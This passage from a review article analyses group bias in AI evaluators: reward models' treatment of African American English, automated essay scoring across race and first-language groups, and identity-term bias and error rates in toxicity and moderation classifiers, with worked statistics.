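Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour replies in the same dialect as the prompt. They kept the prompt fixed and compared rewards for the same reply in standard English and in dialect, so any arbitrary amount the prompt adds to the reward cancels out. All 17 models gave the standard reply a higher reward, whichever variety the prompt used. The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations with standard prompts and 0.57 with dialect prompts. Matching the prompt's dialect therefore mattered little compared with the general preference for the standard version, which may again be partly a preference for text without strange spellings.

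Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, separate the two with a "matching bonus":

bonus = [r(dialect prompt, dialect reply) − r(dialect prompt, standard reply)] − [r(standard prompt, dialect reply) − r(standard prompt, standard reply)]

A penalty that applies to every dialect reply appears in both brackets and cancels. For example, if a clumsy translation lowers a reply's score by one point regardless of the prompt, the bonus doesn't change.

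They calculated the bonus for the DPO stage of ten open models, using the change in each reply's probability as the reward. For African American English, the bonus was negative in nine of the ten models, so training gave the standard reply a larger advantage when the user wrote in the dialect. After adjusting for reply length and probability before training, they found that all ten updates favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

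This is suggestive, but Kou and colleagues chose that analysis after registering their plans. The analysis they had registered gave results in the same direction in nine models, but they were significant in only two. British spelling also differs less from standard American text than a different grammar does. A shortage of examples probably contributes, since dialect-recognition software flagged fewer than 1% of the prompts in two of the preference datasets.

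A reward model that favours replies in standard English may be predicting users' preferences correctly. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English answered difficult questions about short videos with suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using standard English and the other African American English. Participants who noticed the difference trusted the standard assistant more (by 0.19 standard deviations), accepted its suggestions slightly more often (0.12) and preferred it overall (0.44). Some enjoyed the dialect version, while others found it unnatural or mocking. GPT-4 wrote the dialect phrases and other participants vetted them, but people might react differently to better writing or to a more casual task.

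### The same answer to the same problem

Ten newer reward models gave less uniform results. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) used 1,200 reasoning problems that exist in both Standard American and African American English, and had each model score the same correct answer after each version of the problem. Rewards differed significantly between the two versions for eight models. Five of these gave higher rewards after the standard version, and three after the dialect version.

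The direction of the gap also depended on the task. With all ten models pooled, rewards were higher after standard English for algorithm problems (by 0.43 points) and higher after the dialect for logic (0.08) and planning (0.14). There was no significant gap for mathematics. Two models from the Allen Institute for AI, both built on Llama 8B, had gaps of opposite sign, +0.41 for the one that started from the base model and −0.19 for the one that started from the instruction-trained version.

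Elle calls the effects small because none of the four tasks had a pooled effect above 0.25 standard deviations. But models with opposite preferences offset one another when their results are pooled. The test statistic for Skywork's Qwen 8B model implies an effect of 0.42 over all tasks, close to the weakest preference that Mire and colleagues found on translated text.

Elle also had the models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the method that Christian and colleagues had used to compare values. Fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", received higher rewards than those found only in standard texts, such as "regardless", by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. This is weak evidence of a preference for dialect because the words also differ in meaning, and "regardless" is a strange answer to that question in any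 dialect. The result does show that a reward model's scores for isolated words don't predict how it will treat a whole problem.

### Can both studies be right?

The two studies changed different parts of the conversation and measured different things.

| | Mire and colleagues | Elle |
|---|---|---|
| Text that changes dialect | Prompt and both answers, or only the reply | Only the problem |
| Measure | Agreement with labels, and rewards | Reward for one correct answer |
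| Result | Lower accuracy in all 17 models, and higher rewards for standard replies | Gaps in both directions, depending on model and task |

Reward models could consistently penalise replies written in a dialect but react unpredictably to questions written in one. Apart from the isolated words, Elle's design doesn't have them score replies in dialect. Preference training also leaves an arbitrary offset in the scores for each prompt. The two versions of a problem are different prompts, so offsets alone could produce gaps whose direction varies with the task and the starting model.

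Elle's study measured reward gaps, not accuracy, and accuracy can fall even when there is no gap. Suppose a correct answer gets 3 points after both versions of a problem, while a wrong answer gets 1 after the standard version and 3.5 after the dialect one. The gap for the correct answer is zero, but the model scores the wrong answer higher when the problem is in dialect. Elle concludes that the rewards are too unstable to correct the biases that language models acquire earlier in training. That may be true, but testing it would require wrong answers as well as correct ones.

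Neither study measured reward models' accuracy in what is probably the most common situation, where the user writes in a dialect and both answers are in standard English. Kou and colleagues found that five deployed chatbots almost never used features of African American English in their replies, even to users who did. A reward model that loses 4 points when the answers are also in dialect might do well when they are in standard English, or it might do even worse if it misunderstands the request. There is some reason to worry about this, because the language models that Elle tested scored about 3 points lower when the problems were in dialect, but at most 1.2 points lower when the problems had typing errors or were translated into other languages.

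### No new preferences from dialect speakers

Neither study collected new preferences from dialect speakers to test the reward models against. Mire and colleagues reused RewardBench's labels, some of which came from human annotators and others from the assumption that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker model's. Elle used no preferences. The lower accuracy therefore shows that reward models agree less with labels made for standard text, and those labels could be biased against the dialect, as can happen with labels for toxic language.

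Developers who try to fill the gap often convert existing data instead. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes preference data for Australian, Indian and Northern British English in which software rewrote the preferred answers by rule. Such data can teach a model to produce the dialect features in the rules, whether or not speakers want them. In *DialectLLM* (2026), Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues asked native speakers, including linguists, which grammatical features of their own dialects a chatbot should use. Depending on the dialect, they rejected up to 90% of the features in a standard database, including some they considered common in speech.

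A direct test would have speakers of African American English write their own requests and choose between pairs of answers. Pairs written entirely in standard English would measure whether the reward model predicts these users' choices as accurately as other users'. Pairs that differ in dialect would measure whether it correctly predicts which dialect they prefer to read. This test would need more data than one that uses matched requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 78% to 74%, researchers would need about 1,800 comparisons from each group.

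## What has automated essay scoring shown about group differences?

Researchers who want to test reward models on a particular group of users usually have to recruit that group. Testing companies already have the data they need to compare automated essay scoring across groups, because trained raters mark thousands of essays against the same guide and test-takers often state their gender, ethnicity and first language when they register. Essays have also been scored automatically for longer than chatbot answers have. The first version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), a scoring engine still in use, dates from 1966.

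### The standard checks

The simplest check compares average scores. For each group, the analyst calculates

standardised difference = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the scores

The other usual check is quadratic weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − D / D(random)

D is the average squared difference between the machine's score and the human score for the same essay. D(random) is what that average would be if someone paired the two sets of scores at random. Squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

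*Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) gives the usual thresholds for when there is no second human score to compare with: a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 and a standardised difference of at most 0.15 in either direction. A machine can meet these thresholds in two groups and still favour one of them. For example, differences of −0.125 in one group and +0.125 in the other are both acceptable, but the gap between them is 0.25.

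Weighted kappa, like Cohen's kappa, depends on the mix of cases and tends to be lower in a group whose scores vary little. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a language model to place 12,100 essays in three proficiency bands. The pooled kappa was 0.702, just above the threshold, but nine of the 11 first-language groups fell below it. The model put 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 76.1% of Arabic speakers' essays in the right band, yet kappa was 0.53 for German and 0.69 for Arabic. Very few of the German speakers' essays were in the lowest band, so their scores varied less.

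Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, recommend checking that accuracy is similar in every subgroup and that errors average about zero. When they tried the method on a small language model, DistilBERT, they found signs of unfairness between essay topics.

All these checks are less reliable for small groups. If human and machine scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval for a standardised difference is ±0.04 with 1,000 essays but ±0.20 with 50. With 50 essays, the measured difference could therefore exceed the threshold by chance, or fall below it when the true difference is well above it.

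UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* compared the scores that language models gave to mathematics tutoring transcripts with the students' standardised test results. UPchieve found no significant racial differences and took this as a sign that the models weren't biased. But it had only 66 usable sessions, and its statistics imply that about 46 of them entered the main comparison, divided among five groups. The estimated average for students who were both Black and Latino was about 15% below the average for white students, and the study had too few students to show whether that gap was real.

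### E-rater and the people who checked it

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed e-rater, which measures features of an essay such as grammar and organisation and combines them into a score. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared human and machine scores by gender, ethnicity and country.

On the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, e-rater tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. One possible reason, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, is that some students had memorised well-structured paragraphs. Human raters easily noticed when these were off-topic.

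ETS also saw notable differences between human and e-rater scores for some demographic groups on the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used statistical methods and human review of the essays to look for the cause. They proposed that human raters and e-rater combined the evidence differently. Human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater added up all the features with fixed weights.

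Suppose human raters give an essay without a clear argument no more than 3 out of 6, however fluent it is. E-rater might give the same essay a 4 because its grammar and vocabulary outweigh the missing argument. If such essays are more common in one group, that group will get higher scores from e-rater than from people, even though e-rater has no information about group membership. The difference doesn't show which scores are right, and Ramineni and Williamson considered faults in the human scoring as well as in e-rater.

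These group differences in e-rater's scores didn't affect the GRE scores students received, because ETS used e-rater only to check human scores and set a limit on how far the two could differ.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

ETS later tested whether GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, could mark essays without seeing any marked examples. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) describes the test, and The Hechinger Report published figures from an earlier draft of the paper. GPT-4o marked 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, using the same six-point guide as the human raters. ETS didn't tell GPT-4o or the raters the students' race.

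| Students | Mean human score | Mean GPT-4o score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| Asian American | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |

The difference for white, Black and Hispanic students was also about −0.9. Johnson and Zhang thought that the extra penalty for Asian American students wasn't very large but was too large to ignore, and they didn't know its cause.

GPT-4o may have compressed the scale. People gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three. Asian American students had the highest average, so a grader that avoids top marks would lower their scores more. If GPT-4o's score rose by only two-thirds of a point for each point on the human scale, it would score a group with a human average of 4.3 lower by an average of 1.1 points, and a group with a human average of 3.7 lower by 0.9. That 0.2-point difference would account for the whole extra penalty even if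 GPT-4o treated equally good essays the same.

But if GPT-4o had compressed scores along the whole scale, it should also have deducted less from groups with lower human scores. In this collection of essays, people gave Black students lower scores than white students on average, yet GPT-4o scored both groups below the human scores by about the same amount. Either the compression was mostly at the top of the scale, or GPT-4o was also slightly harsher on Black students' essays than on equally good essays by white students, and the group averages don't show which.

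Kwako and Ormerod made a closer comparison using essays from the same collection, PERSUADE. They trained XLNet, an older language model, on human scores and tested it on 10,356 other essays. Overall, its scores agreed well with the human scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.864 and a standardised difference of −0.01. They then weighted the essays so that the compared groups had the same distribution of human scores.

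XLNet scored female students 0.06 standard deviations higher than male students with the same human scores, and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. Both differences were significant, though far below 0.15. The estimate for Asian students was 0.07 higher than for White students, whereas GPT-4o gave Asian students an extra penalty. Students from low-income families and English learners each scored 0.10 lower, but those differences weren't significant.

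Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet magnified the gaps in the human scores, but random error in those scores could produce the same pattern. The two raters who marked each essay had a weighted kappa of 0.745, which suggests a reliability of about 0.85 for their combined score. If Black students' essays were on average half a standard deviation lower in quality than White students' essays, a Black student and a White student with the same human score would still differ in expected quality by about 0.07 standard deviations. A machine that measured quality perfectly would then appear to mark Black students down by that amount, so this result is weak evidence of bias.

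Hiding students' identities doesn't remove all information about their group. On one essay question, Kwako and Ormerod identified English learners with a kappa of 0.75, using the features XLNet had learned for scoring. Predictions were poor for nearly every other question and characteristic. The researchers couldn't tell whether such information affected XLNet's scores.

A grader's scores can also change when the prompt includes information about the student's group. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of risks in education, describes a study in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with different descriptions of the student. The scores changed with cues about race, social class and schooling. A teacher can largely avoid this by leaving out the description, but that wouldn't remove score differences that come from the essay itself.

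Developers sometimes suspect that a scoring model was trained on too few essays from a group. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li added artificial essays for underrepresented racial groups to the training data. They report that this could reduce differences between the model's scores and human scores, even though language models struggled to tell a writer's race from a text. The improvement may therefore have come from more training essays rather than from accurately imitating how each group writes.

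### First languages on the TOEFL

The 12,100 essays in Gayed's study came from the TOEFL in 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. Gayed scored them with Google's Gemma 3 27B after training it on 480 essays about two other questions. The model gave scores in half-point steps up to 5, but the public data group the human scores into only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

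Within each band, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish received higher average scores than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. As a result, the model moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays to a higher band, compared with 34% for the East Asian group. It correctly placed 86% of German speakers' high-band essays, but only 52% of Japanese speakers'.

Gayed considers two explanations. The model may respond to features of a writer's first language that the exam isn't meant to measure, or the European writers may really be better within each band. Each band covers a wide range, and people gave high scores to 43% of the European group's essays and 22% of the East Asian group's. A group with more high scores will probably also have more essays near the top of the medium band.

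The results for individual languages support this second explanation. The study doesn't group Hindi with the European languages, but 58% of Hindi speakers' essays were in the high band, and the model scored Hindi speakers well above average for their bands. Only 28% of Italian speakers' essays were in the high band, and the model scored Italian speakers almost exactly at the average for their bands. Across all 11 languages, the correlation between a group's share of high-band essays and its average score relative to others in the same band was 0.94.

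A rough calculation suggests that real differences within bands explain much, but not all, of the gap. The last column below rests on three assumptions: human scores in each region follow a normal curve that fits the three bands, those scores have a reliability of 0.8, and a fair model's scores equal true quality.

| Band | European minus East Asian score | Gap expected from a fair model |
|---|---|---|
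| Low | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The remaining 0.08 to 0.17 points could come from bias or from the assumptions. The original half-point human scores would help tell these explanations apart, although random error in those scores would still matter.

Gayed also checked whether the model favoured speakers of languages that were common in its 480 training essays. Korean speakers wrote 56 of those essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their bands and Spanish speakers above it. An imbalance in the 480 essays is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though the far larger body of text on which Gemma was first trained could still have had an effect.

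The difference for East Asian writers is in the opposite direction from the one found with e-rater on the TOEFL. If human raters noticed memorised paragraphs that e-rater missed, a language model may also detect them better than e-rater does, but neither study tested this. A developer who replaces one scoring engine with another can't assume that the new one will favour the same groups.

### Children who are still learning English

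Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, studied 541 essays by American children in grades 3 and 4, about 40% of whom were English learners. They compared PEG and three language models with a trained human rater. Detailed instructions and five marked examples greatly improved the language models' agreement with the rater. Claude Sonnet 4's weighted kappa, for example, rose from 0.30 to 0.69. But all four graders still agreed less with the rater on English learners' essays.

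| Grader | Kappa, other pupils | Kappa, English learners |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Three of the graders meet the usual weighted kappa threshold of 0.7 for other pupils, but none meets it for English learners. The sample is too small to establish every gap between the two groups. If weighted kappa varies by chance about as much as a correlation does, PEG's gap is clearly significant, Claude's is borderline, and the other two graders' gaps could be due to chance.

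Huang and Wilson also ran three regressions to test whether English learners had larger squared errors, whether they had larger absolute errors, and whether being an English learner still helped predict the error after accounting for the human score. PEG's absolute errors on the total score, which runs from 6 to 30, were 0.69 points larger for English learners. The language models' squared and absolute errors on the total score did not differ significantly between English learners and other students.

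The third regression seemed to reverse this result. Adding English-learner status explained a further 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation for the language models, which was significant, and 0.6% for PEG, which wasn't. Huang and Wilson conclude that subtle inequities remained in the language models. However, PEG's 0.6% is too close to Gemini's 0.9% to show that PEG scored English learners more fairly. The percentages also don't show whether English learners were scored too high or too low.

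An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing an essay's language while keeping its content. In *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025) took 5,875 essays by students in grades 7 to 10 and inserted spelling errors, Spanish nouns, Spanish cognates of English words (such as "océano"), or mixtures of English and Spanish. They told GPT-4o to mark the content and ignore language errors. They also had it mark the original essays twice to measure how much scores varied when the text stayed the same.

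The better three-quarters of the essays lost more points on average after the changes than when GPT-4o re-marked them unchanged. Spelling errors had the largest effect, probably because they changed more words. The weakest quarter often gained points, but fewer than when re-marked unchanged, and the results were erratic. After some words were replaced with related Spanish ones, one essay's score rose from 15 to 60 out of 100 and another's fell from 45 to 0.

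This is more direct evidence of unequal treatment than a score gap between real groups, because the instructions made language irrelevant to the score. But a program chose which words to change, and in some versions it changed as many as 80% of the eligible words. The size of the effect on real multilingual students depends on how often they write in these ways.

### Twelve LLM judges and no student groups

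In August 2026, Sunkavalli published an audit whose hypotheses and methods were fixed before data collection. Eleven of the twelve judges whose severity varied so much on Brazilian exam essays also marked American ones. The provider of the twelfth had withdrawn it. The audit covered 2,377 essays in all, but it didn't test student subgroups because neither collection included demographic information.

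The results still matter for comparisons between groups, because even a judge that was equally severe with everyone would fail more students in a group with many essays just above the pass mark. Sunkavalli found that the average scores of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale on the American exams, while two trained raters differed by about 1%. If the pass mark on the Brazilian exam had been 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays would have passed with human scores but failed with those of one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite.

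Correcting the judge's average with 100 human-marked essays reduced these wrongful fails to 10%, but 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed. A constant correction works poorly if severity depends on essay quality. All the judges were harsher on better essays than on weaker ones on two of the four American exams, but they showed no such pattern on the third and the opposite pattern on the fourth. Higher-scoring groups, like the Asian American students in the ETS study, could therefore lose more points than others on one exam and fewer on another.

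Changing the version of a judge also changed its average score on the Brazilian exam:

| Change | Points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If Sonnet 4.5 scored one school's essays and Sonnet 4.6 scored another's, the second school would look much weaker even if its students wrote equally well. Sunkavalli had expected such shifts to leave agreement with human scores unchanged, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would usually reveal the four larger shifts, but the smallest needed about 100.

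Each judge was fairly consistent when it scored the same essay repeatedly. For nine of the twelve judges, one score per essay was enough to reach a reliability of 0.8, and the other three needed two. Averaging repeated scores left each judge's bias in place, so it didn't make the judges accurate. The best judge came closer to a trained rater's scores than a second trained rater did on only one of the four American exams.

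Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an essay influences separate marks for qualities such as organisation and grammar. The planned analysis suggested that the effect was slightly stronger in the judges than in trained human raters, but it compared judges on the Brazilian exam with people on the American one. When both marked the same American essays, no judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

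### Did the switch from people to machines change the gap?

An exam may already have a gap between groups under human scoring, and a developer who wants to switch to machine scoring may need to know whether that would widen the gap on particular parts of the exam. aiDIF, a package for the statistical language R, includes a test for this, described in its documentation under *scoring_bias_test* (2026).

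The test uses item response theory, which models the chance of success on each part of an exam, called an item. For an item with two possible marks, one common form is

log-odds(success) = *a*θ + *d*

where θ is the student's ability, *a* is how strongly success depends on ability, and the intercept *d* is higher for an easier item. An item with more than two possible marks has an intercept for each step up the scale. The analyst estimates the intercepts in each group twice, once from human scores and once from machine scores. For group *g*, the shift is

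δ(*g*) = *d*(machine) − *d*(human)

The test statistic is based on the difference between the groups' shifts, δ(2) − δ(1). For example, an item's intercept might fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in the first group and from 0.2 to −0.4 in the second.

| Group | Human intercept | Machine intercept | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The difference is −0.4, so the switch made the item harder for the second group than for the first. The gap of 0.3 under human scoring doesn't count as machine bias. To test for significance, aiDIF divides the difference by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the four intercepts' squared standard errors. If each intercept's standard error is 0.1, the combined one is 0.2 and the statistic is −2.0, which in absolute value is just above the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. The package also rescales the shifts, which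 this example leaves out.

The formula assumes the human and machine estimates are independent. If both come from the same essays, their errors will probably be similar and partly cancel in the shift. With a correlation of 0.6 between the two estimates in each group, the combined standard error in the example would be 0.13 and the statistic −3.2. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the uncertainty and cause the test to miss some real differences.

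As with the regression test, a significant result doesn't show that the machine is less fair than human raters, because the human scores may contain a bias that the machine's scores don't. The documentation describes the test as a way to find bias in specific items, so a developer who suspects an equal penalty against one group on every item should also compare the groups' average scores.

Debelak and Ziegler point out that most essay exams don't divide easily into items. One solution is to treat the separate marks for content, organisation and grammar as items, but the halo effect can then make one biased impression look like bias in every mark. In Sunkavalli's audit, asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect.

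## Do safety classifiers apply the same threshold to every group?

A safety classifier usually scores a text by how likely it is to be harmful, and a platform blocks or reviews every text that scores above a threshold. The classifier's false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts it misses. Even if a platform uses one threshold for everyone, it may not treat all groups the same. If a classifier adds 0.2 to the score of any text containing the word "gay", for example, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold by 0.2 for those texts.

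### How "gay" came to look toxic

Perspective API, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scored online comments for toxicity, gave high scores to harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw traced this problem to the training data, where an unusually large share of the comments with those words were toxic, especially among short comments. They added harmless comments with the same words to even out the proportions.

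Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compared an early version of Perspective's model with a later one that had this extra training. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. They calculated it for three sets of comments:

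| Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low AUC means |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | About the group | The model can't tell them apart |
| Not about the group | About the group | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| About the group | Not about the group | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

On simple test sentences, the early model had an AUC of 0.98 when the toxic and harmless sentences both contained the word "homosexual". But when only the harmless sentence contained it, the AUC was 0.43, so the model gave the harmless sentence the higher toxicity score more than half the time. An auditor who checked accuracy only within the group would have missed this, just as one who checked accuracy only within each language would miss an offset between languages.

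In the later version, the AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91, and for "gay" it rose from 0.57 to 0.84. Yet harmless sentences with "gay" still scored higher than other harmless sentences in 97% of pairs, down from 98%. The extra data had moved their scores below those of most toxic sentences, but not down to the level of other harmless ones. On real comments, the later model was clearly better for short comments, which the extra data had targeted, but improved much less over comments of all lengths.

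Bias can also come from the labels. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2019 study of hate speech data by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech than features of what they called White-aligned English. If people wrongly label harmless dialect comments as toxic, error rates become misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 dialect comments are toxic and raters also label 9 harmless ones as toxic. A perfect classifier would flag only the 10, so it would seem to miss 9 of 19 toxic comments, a false-negative rate of 47%.

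### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services in 2024. The table shows error rates on two of their four datasets. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit abuse, while ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written text that insults groups without using slurs.

| Service | Civil Comments, false positives | Civil Comments, false negatives | ToxiGen, false positives | ToxiGen, false negatives |
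|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI's service is probably a mistake. Half the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the service's reported accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

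Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUC on the dataset was 0.83. It usually scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one, but most hateful texts stayed below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false positives on explicit material. Perspective's good results on Civil Comments may overstate its accuracy, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published that dataset.

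For individual groups, Hartmann and colleagues mostly report pinned AUC, a version of the AUC that mixes a group's texts with a random sample of all texts. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) warns that this measure fails when groups differ in their share of toxic texts. Hartmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each group. On ToxiGen, Amazon's pinned AUC was 86% for texts about women and 68% for texts about Black people, while OpenAI's was between 82% and 93% for all eight groups. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

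These comparisons could be unfair if the texts about one group were harder to classify, so Hartmann and colleagues also compared sentences that differed only in the identity term. Averaged over the five services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, "Being Jewish is fun" 0.40 and "Being Muslim is fun" 0.42. Over the whole experiment, "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, but terms for Latino people usually scored lower than the equivalent terms for white people. Lower scores make a service less likely to flag harmless comments about a group but more likely to miss hateful ones, and the services did tend to miss more hate against Latino and Asian people.

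The services flagged neutral sentences that named LGBT people and missed insults against them that didn't name the group, as one would expect from classifiers that rely too much on identity terms. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), an audit of four services including OpenAI's and Perspective, also reported fairness problems and found that the services' decisions were not robust to changes in wording.

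Some of the errors came from incorrect labels. Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample and judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives, depending on the service, were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of the supposed false negatives were harmless.

### Newer classifiers

Perspective is now deprecated, and platforms are turning to language models that classify text according to a written policy. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models: Meta's Llama-Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge. The table shows how often each model flagged sentences from web pages, depending on whom the sentence mentioned.

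| Classifier | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the classifiers flag marginalised groups too often. But their evidence is flag rates, not error rates, and differences in flag rates, like gaps in average scores, may reflect real differences between the texts. In Borkan and colleagues' data, 21% of comments about transgender people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

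The sample makes this problem worse because it included only sentences that at least one of four simpler filters had flagged. One filter was a list of sexual words, which had flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of those sentences, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Sexual content, rather than the mention of Central Americans, may explain the higher rate.

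Stranisci and colleagues also had two students read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 91.3% of what the classifiers flagged. This suggests that the classifiers flag far too much in general, but the figure covers all groups together, so it doesn't show which groups they misjudge most. The students also decided whether to remove a text, not whether it broke the classifiers' rules.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of when language models refuse requests, makes a similar point about raw refusal rates, which depend partly on how often each group appears in harmful versus harmless test prompts. A model called Airavata complied with 9.0% of harmful prompts about mental disability, while DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with at most 0.6% of harmful prompts about any group.

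Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing a slur against Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, such as to express pride. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

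The systems agreed poorly with the majority of annotators. Across all posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and only two systems, both with extra instructions, beat the 59% accuracy a system would get by calling every post reclaimed. Agreement was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where the best kappa was 0.04. Most values for that slur were negative, but with only 100 posts, a kappa between about −0.2 and 0.2 is compatible with chance.

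WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post for all three slurs, so it would pass a test that required only equal false-positive rates. In fairness, its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group, which a classifier can't know from the text alone.

Adding a sentence allowing reclaimed slurs to ShieldGemma's policy lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for posts with reclaimed slurs and 0.06 for insulting posts. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed slurs, so the model may have gained some ability to distinguish the two, although Chance and Chang describe the shift as uniform and say it didn't help the model tell them apart. The change also made real insults more likely to pass.

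### Equal error rates or equal meaning?

Suppose 28% of comments about gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of other comments. Borkan and colleagues found roughly these shares for comments about gay people and for comments overall. The table compares two imaginary classifiers. The first has the same error rates in both groups. With the second, a flagged comment is equally likely to be toxic in either group.

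| Classifier | Result | About gay people | Other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Harmless comments flagged | 10% | 10% |
| | Toxic comments missed | 20% | 20% |
| | Flagged comments that are toxic | 76% | 41% |
| Equal meaning | Harmless comments flagged | 15% | 1.5% |
| | Toxic comments missed | 12% | 60% |
| | Flagged comments that are toxic | 70% | 70% |

To see where the first classifier's 76% and 41% come from, take 1,000 comments from each group. It flags 224 of the 280 toxic comments about gay people and 72 of the 720 harmless ones, so 224 of its 296 flags are right. Among the other comments, it flags 64 of 80 toxic ones and 92 of 920 harmless ones, so only 64 of 156 flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of comments that are toxic, *t* the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

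share of flags that are right = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, this share is higher wherever *p* is higher.

The second classifier gives every comment either a high or a low score. Among both comments about gay people and other comments, 70% of those with the high score are toxic, as are 5% of those with the low score. A platform that removes every comment with the high score applies the same threshold to both groups, and that threshold has the same meaning for both. But it removes harmless comments about gay people about ten times as often as other harmless comments. This is because 28% of the comments about gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so the classifier must give the high score to 35% of the comments about gay people and fewer than 5% of the others.

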